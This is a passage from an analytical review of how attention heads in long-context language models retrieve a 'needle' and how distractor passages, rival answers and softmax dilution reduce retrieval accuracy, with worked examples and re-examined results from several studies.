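The fraction scales the rest of the text down to the needle's length. In an example with invented numbers, a 12-token needle adds 4.7 to the logit for "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3 in total. An average stretch of 12 tokens outside the needle adds 0.23, so the head gets a high score of 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. A head that favoured "Yuki" equally from every position would score zero. The final score averages this difference over the correct answer tokens in many tests.

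To check the ranking, Gema and colleagues disabled the top heads and ran 800 new NoLiMa tests. They used one-hop questions and texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They replaced each chosen head's query with a fixed average, so its attention no longer depended on the question and spread roughly evenly over the text. They measured the answers with ROUGE-L, which compares the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the expected one. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model, with 50 heads disabled:

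| How the heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| Copy criterion, scored on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Copy criterion, scored on the original needle test | 0.292 |
| Attention-only version of the contrast | 0.148 |
| Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads gave scores between 0.358 and 0.402, so the copy criterion was only a little better than chance at finding the heads needed for NoLiMa. In five of the six models, disabling 50 heads chosen by Logit-Contribution Scoring brought the score close to zero. The models could still do simple arithmetic and recall facts from training, which suggests that disabling these heads mostly damaged retrieval.

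Gema and colleagues found that retrieval hardly changed when they disabled heads that raise the correct name's logit mainly from text outside the needle. They ran this check because the method picks heads that raise that logit, so removing them might lower the score whether or not they retrieve anything.

The attention-only control replaces $\phi_j$ with the attention weight $\alpha_j$ and keeps the same contrast. Disabling the heads it chose lowered the score on Qwen3-8B to 0.148, so more than half of Logit-Contribution Scoring's gain over the copy criterion on NoLiMa required no information about what a head writes. The two methods did about equally well on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only control did better. Disabling 20 heads chosen by attention left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for 20 chosen by Logit-Contribution Scoring.

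Part of the problem may be that the method follows only the direct path from a head to the final logits and ignores what later layers do with the head's output. On Gemma-3-27B, partially correcting for this closed much of the gap when the team disabled many heads, but it made the choice of the first few heads worse. The researchers conclude that, for this model, where a head attends is a better guide than their estimate of what it writes.

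Heads that rank high by Logit-Contribution Scoring also may not be important individually. The researchers tested each head in Qwen3-8B by restoring its activity in a run with a missing or scrambled needle. Only 2 of the 10 most important heads in this test were also in the top 10 by Logit-Contribution Scoring.

### When the name comes after the landmark

Logit-Contribution Scoring sums a head's contributions across the whole needle (the passage that holds the answer), so a head can score high either by attending to the words for the opera house and raising the score of the answer, "Yuki", or by attending to "Yuki" and copying it. NoLiMa's inverted needles, which put the landmark before the name, may force a model to rely on the name itself.

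With a default needle, a head can match Dresden with the landmark's key and write "Yuki" from the landmark's value. With an inverted needle, the landmark's value can't contain the name, so the head has to read from the name's own token. It can still write the name easily, but it needs a trace of the opera house in the name's key to find it. The weaker, second-hand information is now in the key, where it has to compete for attention with every other token in the text.

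This explanation, from Modarressi and colleagues, is still a conjecture. The lower scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B on inverted needles could instead come from the wording, since the inverted sentences are a little more roundabout and a model may have more trouble using "where Yuki lives". They partly allow for this by dividing each score by accuracy in short texts, but awkward wording could matter more as the text grows.

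Measuring each head's logit contributions could test the conjecture directly. In the default order, some heads should raise the logit for "Yuki" based on the landmark, and this contribution should disappear in the inverted order. In the invented example from Gema and colleagues, a head writes "Yuki" from the name of a museum, as the conjecture predicts, but the example isn't evidence that real heads do this because its numbers are made up.

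### Whether words and meaning use separate heads

Nobody has yet shown that one set of attention heads finds passages by their words and another by their meaning. Zhang and colleagues found a small overlap between heads that copy an answer and heads that attend to the relevant passage, but either kind could have found the passage through a repeated word.

The best evidence comes from Gema and colleagues, who ran the original needle test with the NoLiMa heads disabled. Scores fell in five of their six models, though less steeply than on NoLiMa. They infer that some of these heads serve both kinds of retrieval and others serve only retrieval without shared words. But NoLiMa is also the harder test, so disabling shared heads alone could lower its scores faster. A stronger case for separate sets would also need to show that some heads matter for literal matches but not for associations.

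Results on other benchmarks are mixed. On MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, disabling the copying heads did more harm than disabling the NoLiMa heads in OLMo-3.1-32B and both Gemma-3 models. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the NoLiMa heads did more harm, reducing accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08. Oskin cites work by Feucht and colleagues that used ablation to separate a route for copying exact tokens from one that carries meaning across paraphrase and translation. That work supports a division inside the model, but translating a word is a different task from finding a passage in a long text.

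It is also unclear how any of these heads behave when a word-match distractor is present. *Logit-Contribution Scoring* does not test this in its experiments or appendices, and it discusses distractors only as a limitation: if other passages contain information related to the answer, they will raise the total from outside the needle and lower a head's score.

The newspaper sentence would barely affect that total. It contains no name, so it should contribute very little towards "Yuki", and the scaling would spread that small amount over thousands of tokens. If "Dresden" drew a head's attention away from the opera house, the needle's contribution would shrink and the head would get a lower score, as would a head that had never read the needle well.

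## How a distractor takes attention weight from the answer

How much attention weight "Dresden" in the newspaper sentence takes from the opera house depends on how the two passages score, and on how every other token in the text scores. If $s_j$ is the attention score of token $j$, the needle's attention mass is

$$A = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i} e^{s_i}}$$

The sum in the denominator covers every token the head can attend to, including the needle's. A distractor adds to this sum but not to the one in the numerator.

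The exponential turns small differences in score into large differences in weight. A token that scores 1 higher than another gets 2.7 times its weight, and one that scores 8 higher gets almost 3,000 times. A few high-scoring tokens can therefore outweigh thousands of low-scoring ones.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the needle and the distractor have 10 tokens each. The needle's tokens all have the same score, and each filler token scores 8 lower.

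| Filler tokens | Needle's mass without a distractor | With a distractor that scores the same as the needle | With a distractor that scores 2 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 8,000 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 32,000 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Each filler token has $e^{-8}$, or about 0.000335, times the attention weight of a needle token, so 8,000 filler tokens weigh as much as 2.7 needle tokens. Without a distractor, the needle's 10 tokens get 10 / (10 + 2.7) = 0.79 of the attention. A 10-token distractor with the same score adds another 10 to the denominator, and the needle's share falls to 10 / 22.7 = 0.44.

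Suppose the model fails once the needle's attention mass drops below 0.35, roughly where Liu found that one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, began to fail. Without a distractor, the model can handle about 55,000 filler tokens. An equal-scoring distractor reduces that to about 26,000, because its 10 tokens take as much weight as 30,000 filler tokens.

If the distractor scores 2 higher than the needle, it gets 7.4 times the needle's attention weight. The needle's attention mass is then 0.12 even with no filler, so the model fails at every context length. In this example, a distractor can score at most 0.62 higher than the needle without causing failure on its own.

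The distractor that scores the same as the needle takes the most attention weight in the shortest text, where the needle's weight falls from 0.97 to 0.49, but the model still succeeds. At 32,000 tokens the distractor takes less weight, and the model fails. This would fit the newspaper test, in which GPT-4o lost little accuracy in short texts but most of its effective length. The fit is only suggestive without measurements of GPT-4o's attention.

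The newspaper sentence probably doesn't score highly throughout, since "daily newspaper" has little to do with the question. Suppose "Dresden" scores 2 higher than the needle's tokens and the other nine tokens score the same as filler. The needle's mass is then 0.56, 0.50 and 0.36 at the three lengths. That one word shortens the usable length by 22,000 tokens, to about 33,000.

Real heads start lower than this. In Liu's five models, the selected heads put between 0.51 and 0.77 of their attention on the needle even in a short prompt with nothing around the needle. Part of the rest probably goes to the prompt's first tokens, which attract attention whatever they contain (an "attention sink"). The 0.35 threshold is an average over eight heads in one model, and Liu reports that other models fail at different points.

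### The margin needed in a longer text

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove two results about a needle of a single token. The first concerns near ties. If $m$ distractor tokens score no more than $\Delta$ below the needle, the needle's weight is at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + m e^{-\Delta}}$$

Ten tokens that score within 1 of the needle thus limit its weight to 0.21, however low the rest of the text scores.

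Their other result gives the margin that guarantees the needle a chosen weight $w$. If there are $N$ other tokens and the needle leads each of them by at least

$$\log\left(\frac{N w}{1-w}\right)$$

then its weight is at least $w$. (All logarithms here are natural.) For a weight of 0.35, the margin must be 6.3 with 1,000 other tokens and 9.8 with 32,000. Every doubling of the text adds about 0.7. This is the worst case, in which every other token trails by exactly the margin. Most tokens in a real text should score lower than the closest competitor, so a smaller margin can be enough.

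If the gap between the answer's score and the other scores can't grow, the answer's attention weight must eventually shrink as the context gets longer. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that when all scores stay within fixed limits, every item's weight falls in inverse proportion to the number of items. The paper also reports that in a model trained on sets of up to 16 items, one head's attention spread out as the sets grew larger.

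A needle can lose attention weight this way while still having the highest score. *DySCO* reports this pattern in query-focused retrieval heads, in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. As the context grew, these heads still ranked the relevant passage highly but gave it less weight, and the models' performance fell. In the worked example without a distractor, the needle also has the top score at every length but loses half its weight by 32,000 tokens.

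One way to counter dilution by filler is to multiply all the attention scores by a factor that grows with context length. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, show for a simplified model that the factor should grow as the logarithm of the number of tokens. With a smaller factor, attention becomes nearly uniform and the tokens' vectors collapse towards a single direction, while with a larger one, tokens stop exchanging information. Scaling can't help when a distractor outscores the needle, because it also multiplies the distractor's lead. It may also reduce the accuracy of a model trained without it. When Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, sharpened a trained model's attention, its accuracy fell.

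### The effect of the first distractors

Gao and colleagues' main experiment measured how accuracy changes as competing passages replace filler in a text of fixed length. They took questions from four question-answering datasets and put the passage containing the answer among other passages of about 100 to 150 tokens, in random order. They used three kinds of filler:

- Easy passages repeat a simple text about green grass, a blue sky and a yellow sun.
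- Random passages come from arbitrary Wikipedia articles.
- Hard passages are the Wikipedia passages that BM25 retrieved for the question, except those in which GPT-4o mini found the answer.

The researchers mixed hard passages with either easy or random ones, varied the share of hard passages from 0% to 100%, and asked 200 questions at each share. GPT-4o mini marked the answers. The researchers checked 400 of its verdicts by hand and found 17 correct answers that it had marked wrong.

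These are the percentages of correct answers at 128,000 tokens for one dataset, Natural Questions, with hard and easy passages:

| Hard share | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0 | 68.0 | 91.5 |
| 1% | 85.5 | 69.0 | 88.0 |
| 5% | 76.0 | 42.5 | 87.0 |
| 10% | 72.5 | 45.5 | 84.5 |
| 20% | 70.5 | 34.0 | 81.5 |
| 60% | 63.5 | 40.0 | 79.5 |
| 100% | 62.0 | 32.5 | 77.5 |

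Gao and colleagues summarize each column by dividing the drop between 0% and 10% hard passages by the total drop between 0% and 100%. This drop ratio would be 0.1 if every hard passage did equal damage. Their text gives a ratio of 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B on these questions, but their tables give 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B. With either figure, more than half the total drop occurs by the time 10% of the passages are hard.

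The pattern is weaker in the largest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, which has a ratio of 0.50 here, 0.32 on TriviaQA and 0.22 on PopQA. The ratios are rough, because a score based on 200 questions has a standard error of around three points. When the total drop is small, the ratio is almost meaningless. On HotpotQA with random filler, for example, Llama 3.1 8B went from 49.0 to 43.5 and back up to 48.0.

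The "first drop" also contains many passages. A text of 128,000 tokens holds about 1,000 of these passages, so 10% is about 100 and 1%, the smallest share tested, is about ten. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a single distractor does in a text this long, whereas the newspaper test added only one sentence. Ten hard passages changed the scores on Natural Questions by no more than 3.5 points, which could be noise, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on TriviaQA by 18 points.

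Resemblance to the question does not cause all of the damage. When random passages replaced all the easy ones and no hard passages were present, Llama 3.1 8B lost 4.5 points on Natural Questions. Qwen2.5-7B lost 23.5, about two-thirds of what it lost when every passage was hard. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 90.0 to 69.0 with random passages and did no worse with hard ones. Varied prose apparently lowers scores for some models and tasks even when it is unrelated to the question.

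Gao and colleagues used BM25 to select hard passages that share words with the question. A Wikipedia passage that shares several words with a question usually shares its topic too, so these passages are not pure word-match distractors either.

### Why the curve is steep at first

Gao and colleagues derive the shape of the curve from softmax. If $p$ is the hard share, the needle's mass is

$$A(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b + c}$$

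Here $a$ is the distractors' total weight relative to the needle's if all of them are easy, $b$ is the same quantity if all of them are hard, and $c$ covers the question and instructions. Hard passages score higher, so $b$ is larger than $a$, and the denominator rises linearly with $p$. $A(p)$ is therefore strictly decreasing and convex, which means it falls quickly at first and then levels off.

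The published formulas for $a$ and $b$ use the number of distractor tokens, but they should use the ratio of distractor tokens to needle tokens. This correction keeps the curve convex but makes it less steep.

The curve is convex whenever hard passages score even slightly higher than easy ones, so convexity alone also does little to explain a large first drop. If $b$ were only modestly larger than $a$, the curve would be almost straight, and the first tenth of the hard passages would cause little more than a tenth of the total drop. A large first drop requires a large difference in scores, so the researchers measured that difference next.

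### Margins on retrieval heads

The margins for Llama 3.1 8B come from the small set of heads that gave the needle the highest scores in a separate sample of questions. In these heads, the needle outscored easy passages by about 7 to 10 and hard passages by only 2 to 3. The average gap between the two margins was 5.83, compared with 6.52 in Llama 3.2 1B.

A gap of 5.83 gives each hard token about 340 times the weight of an easy one. With 10% hard passages, their share of the distractors' total weight is

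$$\frac{0.1 \times 340}{0.1 \times 340 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.97$$

The paper mistakenly gives the easy share as 0.99 instead of 0.9, but the result is still 97%. The gap was widest, at 8.0, when only 1% of passages were hard, and narrowed to 4.1 when 90% were. At the 8.0 gap, about ten hard passages in a thousand account for 97% of the distractors' weight.

That figure describes how the distractors divide their weight among themselves, not how much weight the needle keeps. A rough estimate of the needle's share assumes that all passages have the same length, that the needle's attention score before softmax is 8 higher than an easy distractor's and 2.5 higher than a hard one's, and that the rest of the prompt gets no weight. With 1,000 distractors, the needle then gets 0.75 of the attention if none are hard, 0.46 if ten are, 0.11 if a hundred are and 0.01 if all are. The first tenth of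 the hard passages would cause almost nine-tenths of the loss in attention, compared with 58% of the loss in accuracy on Natural Questions.

Yet Llama 3.1 8B still answered 62% of those questions when every distractor was hard and its estimated mass on the needle was only 0.01. A model that failed whenever that mass fell below 0.35 would have answered far fewer. The estimate may be too low, or other heads may have supplied the answer. The model may also have known some answers from training, since the questions in these datasets are about facts in Wikipedia. In that case, the plateau at high shares of hard distractors partly reflects what the model can answer without the passage. Scores with the passage removed would show how much, but Gao and colleagues don't report them.

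Their margins can also miss word matches, because averaging a passage's scores over all its tokens before comparing it with the needle can hide one very high score. In the earlier example where only "Dresden" stands out, the sentence gets about three-quarters as much attention weight as the needle, nearly all of it on that word. Yet its average score is 7 below the needle's, which makes it look like an easy distractor.

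A single word would have to score 750 higher to raise the average of a 125-token passage by 6, which isn't plausible. The hard passages must therefore score higher across many of their tokens, through several shared words, the shared topic or both. The measurement supports the general account of competition for attention, but the newspaper sentence may compete differently, through one token.

### The highest score among many distractors

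Nobody planted the competing passages in an ordinary long document, but the longer the document is, the more likely it is that one of them scores highly by chance. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, turn this idea into a theorem. They make these assumptions:

- The answer depends on a single attention step, in which the needle's score is at most $\gamma$.
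- The $N$ distractors have independent scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
- When the needle's weight is below a threshold $\rho$, the chance of a correct answer is at most $a_0$, for example the chance of a lucky guess.

With the standard softmax, accuracy then can't exceed

$$a_0 + (1-a_0)\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma + \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}{\sigma}\right)\right]^N$$

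where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

The proof considers only the highest-scoring distractor. If its score exceeds the needle's by at least $\log((1-\rho)/\rho)$, that distractor alone pushes the needle's weight below the threshold $\rho$. For $\rho = 0.35$, this lead is 0.62, as in the worked example. The expression in square brackets is the probability that one distractor's lead is smaller than this, and raising it to the power $N$ gives the probability that all $N$ distractors' leads are.

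As $N$ grows, that probability falls to zero unless $\gamma$ grows too. To keep accuracy at a fixed level above $a_0$, the needle's score must grow at least as fast as

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$$

apart from a term that stays bounded. Because the distractors' average score is zero, $\gamma$ is the needle's lead over an average distractor. For an invented case with $\sigma = 1$, $\rho = 0.35$, $a_0 = 0$ and a fixed lead of 3, the theorem limits accuracy to 99% with 100 distractors, 86% with 1,000 and 23% with 10,000.

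Meeting this requirement doesn't guarantee success, because the proof ignores all the other distractors. In the invented case with 100 distractors, their combined weight is typically about eight times the needle's, so the needle's mass is only about 0.11. The limit of 99% is true but far too generous. When all the distractors count, the lead must grow much faster:

| Distractors | $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ | Lead that typically gives the needle a mass of 0.35 |
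|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 9.1 |

The last column grows as $\log N$, the worst-case rate that Bansal and colleagues derived. So even under Ghaffari and colleagues' assumptions, $\sqrt{\log N}$ is only a minimum growth rate.

$N$ is also hard to determine from a real text, because Ghaffari and colleagues intend it to count only distractors with a real chance of scoring near the needle. They call this the effective distractor count. A text could double in length without changing $N$ if the added half were irrelevant. This definition makes the theorem more plausible but harder to test.

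Real text breaks the assumption that scores are independent. If a chapter is set in Dresden, many of its sentences will match a question that mentions Dresden, and their scores will rise together. Attention also depends on a sentence's position. In an appendix, Ghaffari and colleagues hid a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 other sentences and measured the attention of Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. Some positions drew more attention than others regardless of what the sentences said. With 100 sentences, a statistical test clearly rejected independence in both models.

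Both models' scores also had more extreme values than a normal distribution would give, which could make a very high-scoring distractor more common than the theorem predicts. The average highest score in Llama-3-8B was still within 7% of $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ at all three lengths. Gemma's was close at 20 and 100 sentences but reached 4.18 at 50, where the prediction was 2.80. These figures come from ten trials per length. They use the logarithm of each sentence's total attention weight, so they don't test the raw scores directly.

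An accuracy test adds little support for the theorem. GPT-4o had to find a fact hidden among 100 to 1,000 sentences from a novel and several decoys, which gave other values in similar wording. It was right in all ten trials with 100 sentences and in eight of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. With so few trials, this difference could easily be due to chance. Ghaffari and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off at 78%, much higher than a model would score by choosing at random among several values.

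The single attention step is also a strong assumption. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads across 32 layers, and a head that gives the opera house little weight at one token of the question may give it more at another, or a different head may do so. But if many heads give more weight to "Dresden" for the same reason, the additional heads would help less than their number suggests.

The theorem's account of chance competition doesn't quite fit the newspaper test. The haystack filter probably removed many of the highest scores that would have occurred naturally. The newspaper sentence's score didn't depend on how many other sentences surrounded it, so even the shortest haystack contained a high-scoring competitor.

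## Which kind of similarity does the damage

The newspaper sentence shares the word "Dresden" with the question and almost nothing else. Most distractors in other experiments share the question's words, topic and sentence pattern, and often contain a plausible answer. When such a distractor lowers accuracy, it is unclear which of these features caused the drop. A few experiments varied some of them separately, but none isolated all four.

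### Topic and names in short problems

In an early study of this question, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 easy school arithmetic problems. They varied whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it reused a character's name, and whether its number was similar in size to those in the problem. In a problem about Jeanne buying tickets for fairground rides, an on-topic sentence might mention how far Jeanne's neighbor rides to the bus station every day, while an off-topic one might give somebody's shoe size.

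These are the percentages of correct answers from code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, with three prompts. The step-by-step prompt shows a worked solution, the least-to-most prompt splits the problem into smaller questions, and the program prompt has the model write Python code.

| Added sentence | Step-by-step | Least-to-most | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 94.0 | 83.0 |
| On topic | 63.1 | 70.8 | 44.1 |
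| Off topic | 80.7 | 83.4 | 63.5 |
| Reuses a name | 68.3 | 77.0 | 50.7 |
| Uses new names | 76.6 | 78.2 | 58.4 |
| Number of similar size | 70.2 | 77.2 | 54.3 |
| Number of very different size | 74.6 | 77.8 | 54.5 |

An on-topic sentence lowered scores by 13 to 19 points more than an off-topic one, while reusing a name lowered them by 1 to 8 points. Topic made the larger difference, although Shi and colleagues stress word overlap when they summarize their findings. The two are hard to separate even here, because an on-topic sentence can also repeat the problem's words, such as "rides" in Jeanne's case.

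These problems are only a few sentences long, and the model needs nearly all of each one. The results therefore concern distraction during reasoning and provide little evidence about finding one passage in a long text.

### Rival answers

Liu tested retrieval directly, using the needle about the secret code of the river and five open models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each comparison changes the text around the needle but keeps the total length and the needle's position fixed. The neutral filler is random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The competing sentences follow the needle's pattern, each with a noun drawn at random from a list of 51. Most are same-format distractors, but occasionally the noun drawn is "river" again, which makes the sentence a rival-value distractor.

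The prompt ends with the words "The secret code of the river is", and Liu measures the probability that the model gives to the correct number. If $p_{\text{short}}$ is that probability when nothing surrounds the needle and $p$ is the probability in the longer text, the loss is

$$\Delta = \log\left(\frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p}\right)$$

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. A loss of 0.02 nats lowers the probability by 2%, a loss of 0.69 halves it, and a loss of 3.24 divides it by about 25.

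Neutral filler barely affected retrieval. With 32,000 tokens of random numbers, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a median loss of 0.004 nats, and its accuracy stayed at 96% or above with every kind of neutral filler. Three of the other models did equally well up to 4,000 tokens. OLMo-2-1B was the exception, with a loss of 0.57 nats at 2,048 tokens. When competing sentences replaced the filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B's median loss at 32,000 tokens rose to 4.76 nats, and its accuracy between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens was 11% to 21%.

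Nearly all the damage came from rivals. These are the average losses in texts of up to 2,048 tokens, in nats, with the approximate ratio between them:

| Model | No rival value | Ratio | At least one rival value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.020 | 110 | 2.238 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.022 | 63 | 1.381 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.058 | 48 | 2.796 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.175 | 10 | 1.812 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.344 | 9 | 3.239 |

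Liu describes this as a single rival multiplying the loss by 9 to 110. But the right-hand column includes texts with several rivals, and a text of 2,048 tokens contains 3.2 on average. Texts with rivals also tend to be longer. The counts for Qwen2.5-1.5B at exactly 2,048 tokens are easier to interpret. A simple standard for comparison is a reader who finds every code for the river. The best that reader could do is divide the probability evenly among the codes, which gives a loss of $\log(n+1)$ with $n$ rivals.

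| Rival values | Measured loss | Loss from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |
| 6 or more | 3.45 | 1.95 or more |

So even a perfect reader would incur about half of the measured loss. Overconfidence could account for much of the rest. A model that puts 90% probability on one of two codes and 10% on the other, and favors the right one half the time, loses 1.2 nats on average. The unavoidable share is larger in long texts. At 32,768 tokens, the average text contains about 50 rivals, and splitting probability evenly among the candidates would account for 3.9 of the 4.76 nats lost.

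The same problem affects a small test by Ghaffari and colleagues. They hid a sentence containing a secret code among 50 others, then replaced some of the others with decoys that differed from it only in the number. They tested Gemma-3-4B 15 times at each setting.

| Decoys | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 67% | 33% | 40% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
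| Picking a code at random | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 9% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

Ghaffari and colleagues point to the steep fall after the first two decoys. But random picking would also produce a steep fall at the start, and the results are close enough to that curve that so few trials can't rule it out. Gemma could have found every code in the text and then picked one at random.

Rival values produce the largest losses in these experiments, but much of the loss comes from asking a question with no single answer, so these losses are a poor guide to the newspaper sentence's effect.

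### Many shared words with little harm

The same-format sentences in Liu's test are more informative about word overlap. A sentence such as "The secret code of the lamp is 7302" contains six of the eight words in "what is the secret code of the river?" Yet texts without a rival lost only 0.02 to 0.34 nats. In a separate test, Liu inserted up to five such sentences, and their number explained at most 0.3% of the variation in loss.

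Sentences that shared most of the question's words therefore did little harm when they lacked "river", the one word that distinguishes the needle from its competitors. It is unknown whether repeating "river" would be harmful by itself, because every competing sentence that names the river also gives it a code. A sentence about an article on the river in the daily newspaper could test this, since it would repeat the word without giving a code.

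The finding about format also extends only to 2,048 tokens, because all the longer texts of competing sentences contained at least one rival. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence at greater length. They tested haystacks of 2,000 to 128,000 tokens made entirely of invented biographies, with sentences such as "The hobby of Andrew Xavier Jimenez is radio-controlled model collecting" in the simplest version. GPT-4o and two Qwen2.5 models built for contexts of a million tokens scored above 85% on the group of tasks that mainly require retrieval. Strong models can evidently handle many same-format sentences when a full name tells them apart, although Yang and colleagues also conclude that a higher density of distractors limits performance.

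### Does lost attention explain the errors?

For each trial, Liu also recorded the needle's attention mass, $A$, averaged over the eight heads that attended to the needle most in the short prompt. Competing sentences lowered $A$ to between 0.17 and 0.31, depending on the model. Across 126,473 trials, $\log(1/A)$ explained between 35% and 58% of the trial-to-trial variance in loss, while the logarithm of the text's length explained only 2% to 8%.

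The loss also grew faster than the attention mass shrank. In the fitted lines, halving the mass divides the probability of the right code by between 2.6 and 16, depending on the model. If the probability were proportional to the mass, it would only halve.

The comparison slightly understates the effect of length, because most of the trials ranged only from 512 to 2,048 tokens, and something that varies by a factor of four can't explain much variance. But between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, attention still explained more of the variance than length did, about a third compared with 2% or 3% in two models. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found that accuracy on other tasks fell even when they hid the extra tokens from attention. Liu replies that hiding tokens leaves an unnatural gap between positions, and that the same filler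 did not reduce retrieval accuracy when it stayed visible.

These results show that lost attention predicts errors, but not that it causes them, because Liu measured attention and loss in the same run and never changed the attention directly. A rival code could draw attention from the needle and also make its own number more likely through other heads. The lost attention would then accompany the error without fully causing it. To test this, a researcher could force the attention back onto the needle and see whether the right answer returned.

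A more important limit for word-match distractors is that the strong relationship comes almost entirely from texts in which the question has more than one answer. In texts with no rival value, attention mass explained only 2% to 10% of the variance, though losses there are small, so there is less to explain. The relationship therefore offers little direct evidence about distractors that contain no answer.

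### Shared patterns against shared names

Ghaffari and colleagues compared several kinds of distractor at one length, about 20,000 tokens. Each text held 300 short records, and one of them answered a question about a character from popular fiction, such as "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?" The model had to give the answer, Dragonstone, and cite the number of the record. The other 299 records were of one kind:

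- Unrelated records describe objects, such as a dragon egg, in the manner of a catalogue.
- Same-world records give other facts from the same fictional world, such as battles or family lines.
- Same-pattern records repeat the needle's pattern, "X's castle is Y", for characters with quite different names.
- Same-surname records also repeat the pattern, but for characters who share the surname, such as Robert Baratheon.

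The researchers padded the records to equal length and balanced the needle's position. They excluded failed calls, so the number of answers varies.

| Distractors | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 100% of 51 | 100% of 60 | 100% of about 22 |
| Same world | 100% of 36 | 100% of 60 | 100% of about 20 |
| Same pattern | 88.9% of 36 | 96.7% of 60 | about 85% of 16 |
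| Same surname | 100% of 32 | 98.3% of 60 | about 89% of 14 |

Unlike in the arithmetic problems, a shared topic did no measurable harm. The same-pattern records did the most harm in all three models, and adding the surname did not increase it. Ghaffari and colleagues conclude that a shared structure does more harm than a shared name.

The numbers behind this are small. Claude's fall of 11.1 points is four wrong answers, and it is the only statistically significant drop from the unrelated records (95% interval 2.8 to 22.2 points). More than a third of Claude's calls failed, and Gemma rejected 96% of its calls. In the comparison that matters most here, Claude made four errors with the same pattern and none with the same surname. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time, by Fisher's exact test.

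Ghaffari and colleagues' explanation for the ordering doesn't quite work either. They propose that the first name still sets Stannis apart from Robert, which would explain why sharing a surname does little harm. But in the same-pattern records both names differ, so they should be at least as easy to tell apart. Chance may be a better explanation, or the surname records may contain fewer distinct people, since the Baratheon family presumably has far fewer than 299 members.

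Still, the experiment counts against the simple theory that a distractor does more harm the more words it shares with the question. The same-surname records share the most words, and the two frontier models handled them almost perfectly. Repeated words could still do some harm, though. The same-pattern records repeat "castle" from the question, which the unrelated and same-world records generally don't, and they also offer a castle as a possible answer. Moving from same-world to same-pattern records therefore changes the pattern, the repeated word and the possible answer all at once. The researchers' similarity check compares only the characters' names, so it can't rule out an effect of "castle".

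When Claude answered incorrectly, it also cited the wrong record, which means it failed to find the needle. GPT-4.1 cited the right record every time, even for the two same-pattern questions it got wrong, so its small drop doesn't look like a retrieval failure.

### Near-miss answers

The distractors in Chroma's test resemble the needle more closely than any of these except the rival values. The question is "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and the needle answers it in nearly the same words. Each of the four distractors is a piece of writing advice with one detail wrong. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts are unreliable, but it published its code and tested models from several companies.

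| Sentence | What it describes | Question's words it repeats, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Needle | The best tip from a college classmate | 9 |
| Distractor 1 | The best tip from a college professor | 8 |
| Distractor 2 | The worst advice from a college classmate | 10 |
| Distractor 3 | The best advice from a classmate in high school | 10 |
| Distractor 4 | Advice from a college classmate that the speaker no longer thinks the best | 11 |

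Three of the distractors repeat more of the question's words than the needle does, because the needle uses "tip" and "received" where the question uses "advice" and "got". The words were counted by hand.

Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, adding all four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer texts. Chroma gives these results only as charts. In one combination of needle and haystack, distractor 3 did the most harm, and distractors 2 and 3 appeared most often in wrong answers. If the charts number the distractors in the order Chroma prints them, the one with the most shared words was not the most harmful. One question is very little evidence, but it agrees with the surname result that counting shared words doesn't predict the harm well.

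When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 often replied that the text contained no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. Both count as failures in an accuracy score, but only a confident wrong answer taken from a distractor shows that the model mistook the distractor for the needle.

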